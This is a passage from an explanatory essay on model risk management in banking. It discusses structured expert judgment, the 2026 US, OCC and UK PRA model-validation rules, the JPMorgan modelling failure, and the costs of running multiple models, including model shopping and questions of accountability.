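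Structured expert judgment has more evidence behind it. In Roger Cooke's version, experts first give ranges for quantities the organizers already know. Experts get more weight on the real questions if their ranges are narrow and contain the true value about as often as they should. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 such studies in 2017, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the forecasts. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies on a measure that combines reliability and precision, but equal weights did better on reliability alone. The method also requires test questions that resemble the real one. Experts who all learned from one model could score well on familiar questions and then all be wrong on a new one.

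### What bank rules require

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced the model risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011. The new version keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means that the people who examine a model should have the expertise to criticize it, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed. JPMorgan's validators seem to have lacked at least some of these qualities in 2012. The guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act against unsafe practices. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

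Because that guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems. On November 4, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for them, which uses the government's new name for AI, "super intelligence". Examiners can judge a system by what it could do wrong rather than by how advanced it is. For example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework includes independent challenge but creates no requirement to add up AI risk across a bank. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

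The British principles took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks, building societies and some investment firms that calculate their capital with approved internal models, but not to insurers. The PRA expects the people who validate a model to report to different managers from the people who build or own it, and it expects boards to challenge the results of the most important models. After a major change to a model, a bank should compare the old and new results with what happened. At JPMorgan, such a comparison would have raised the question of why measured risk had suddenly halved.

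These principles remain in force. The PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) clarifies that meeting them is not a condition for getting an internal model approved, and that newly approved firms have 12 months to comply. Banks with approved models now also assess their stress-test models against the same principles. Breeden wrote in April that the Bank intended to build on them during 2026, using what it has learned about AI from firms.

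The US guidance and the British principles both cover dependence between models and the independence of the people who validate them. Neither includes a test for whether an analyst, a reviewer and a board are all using the same model to judge a decision. A good validator might have questioned the heat pump company's demand model. But once the model had passed validation, the company could have followed both documents and still counted four approvals that all rested on one assumption.

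### Cost, convenience and responsibility

The most obvious objection to these safeguards is their cost. Suppose a serious failure of the main model happens about once in 20 years and costs $10 million, or $500,000 a year on average. A second model that costs $200,000 a year pays for itself only if it reveals errors, and people act on them, often enough to prevent at least 40 percent of that loss. For many routine decisions, a second model won't be worth the money. Recording first judgments and asking outsiders are much cheaper, and an institution can reserve a full second model for decisions where it could not recover from a mistake.

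Having several models also lets people choose the answer they want, which the working party calls model shopping. Suppose two sales forecasts are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10. A manager who always uses the higher one will be about 5.6 too high on average, and with three such forecasts about 8.5 too high. Averaging two forecasts instead would introduce no bias and reduce the standard deviation to about 7.1. So a careless institution can be worse off with more models. The remedy is to decide before seeing any results which model sets the main figure and what the others are for, and to keep every result on file. Forbidding a second model does not prevent model shopping, since people can replace the only one, as happened at JPMorgan's unit.

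The third objection is that responsibility becomes unclear when several people and models contribute to a decision. If the forecasts disagree and the decision goes badly, everyone can point to a forecast that supported them. But one person can still be responsible for a decision that draws on several independent sources. British rules suggest how, because they make a named senior manager accountable for the whole system of model risk management, while each model also has an owner. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board consider overall accountability more important than having a person approve each AI decision.

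Accountability can also make people more cautious about disagreeing with the official model, since following it is the safest way to avoid blame. An institution can reduce this pressure by having decision-makers record which forecasts they rejected and why, then judging them on those reasons as well as on the outcome. A manager who overruled the model for a good reason and was wrong should be treated no worse than one who followed it and made the same loss.
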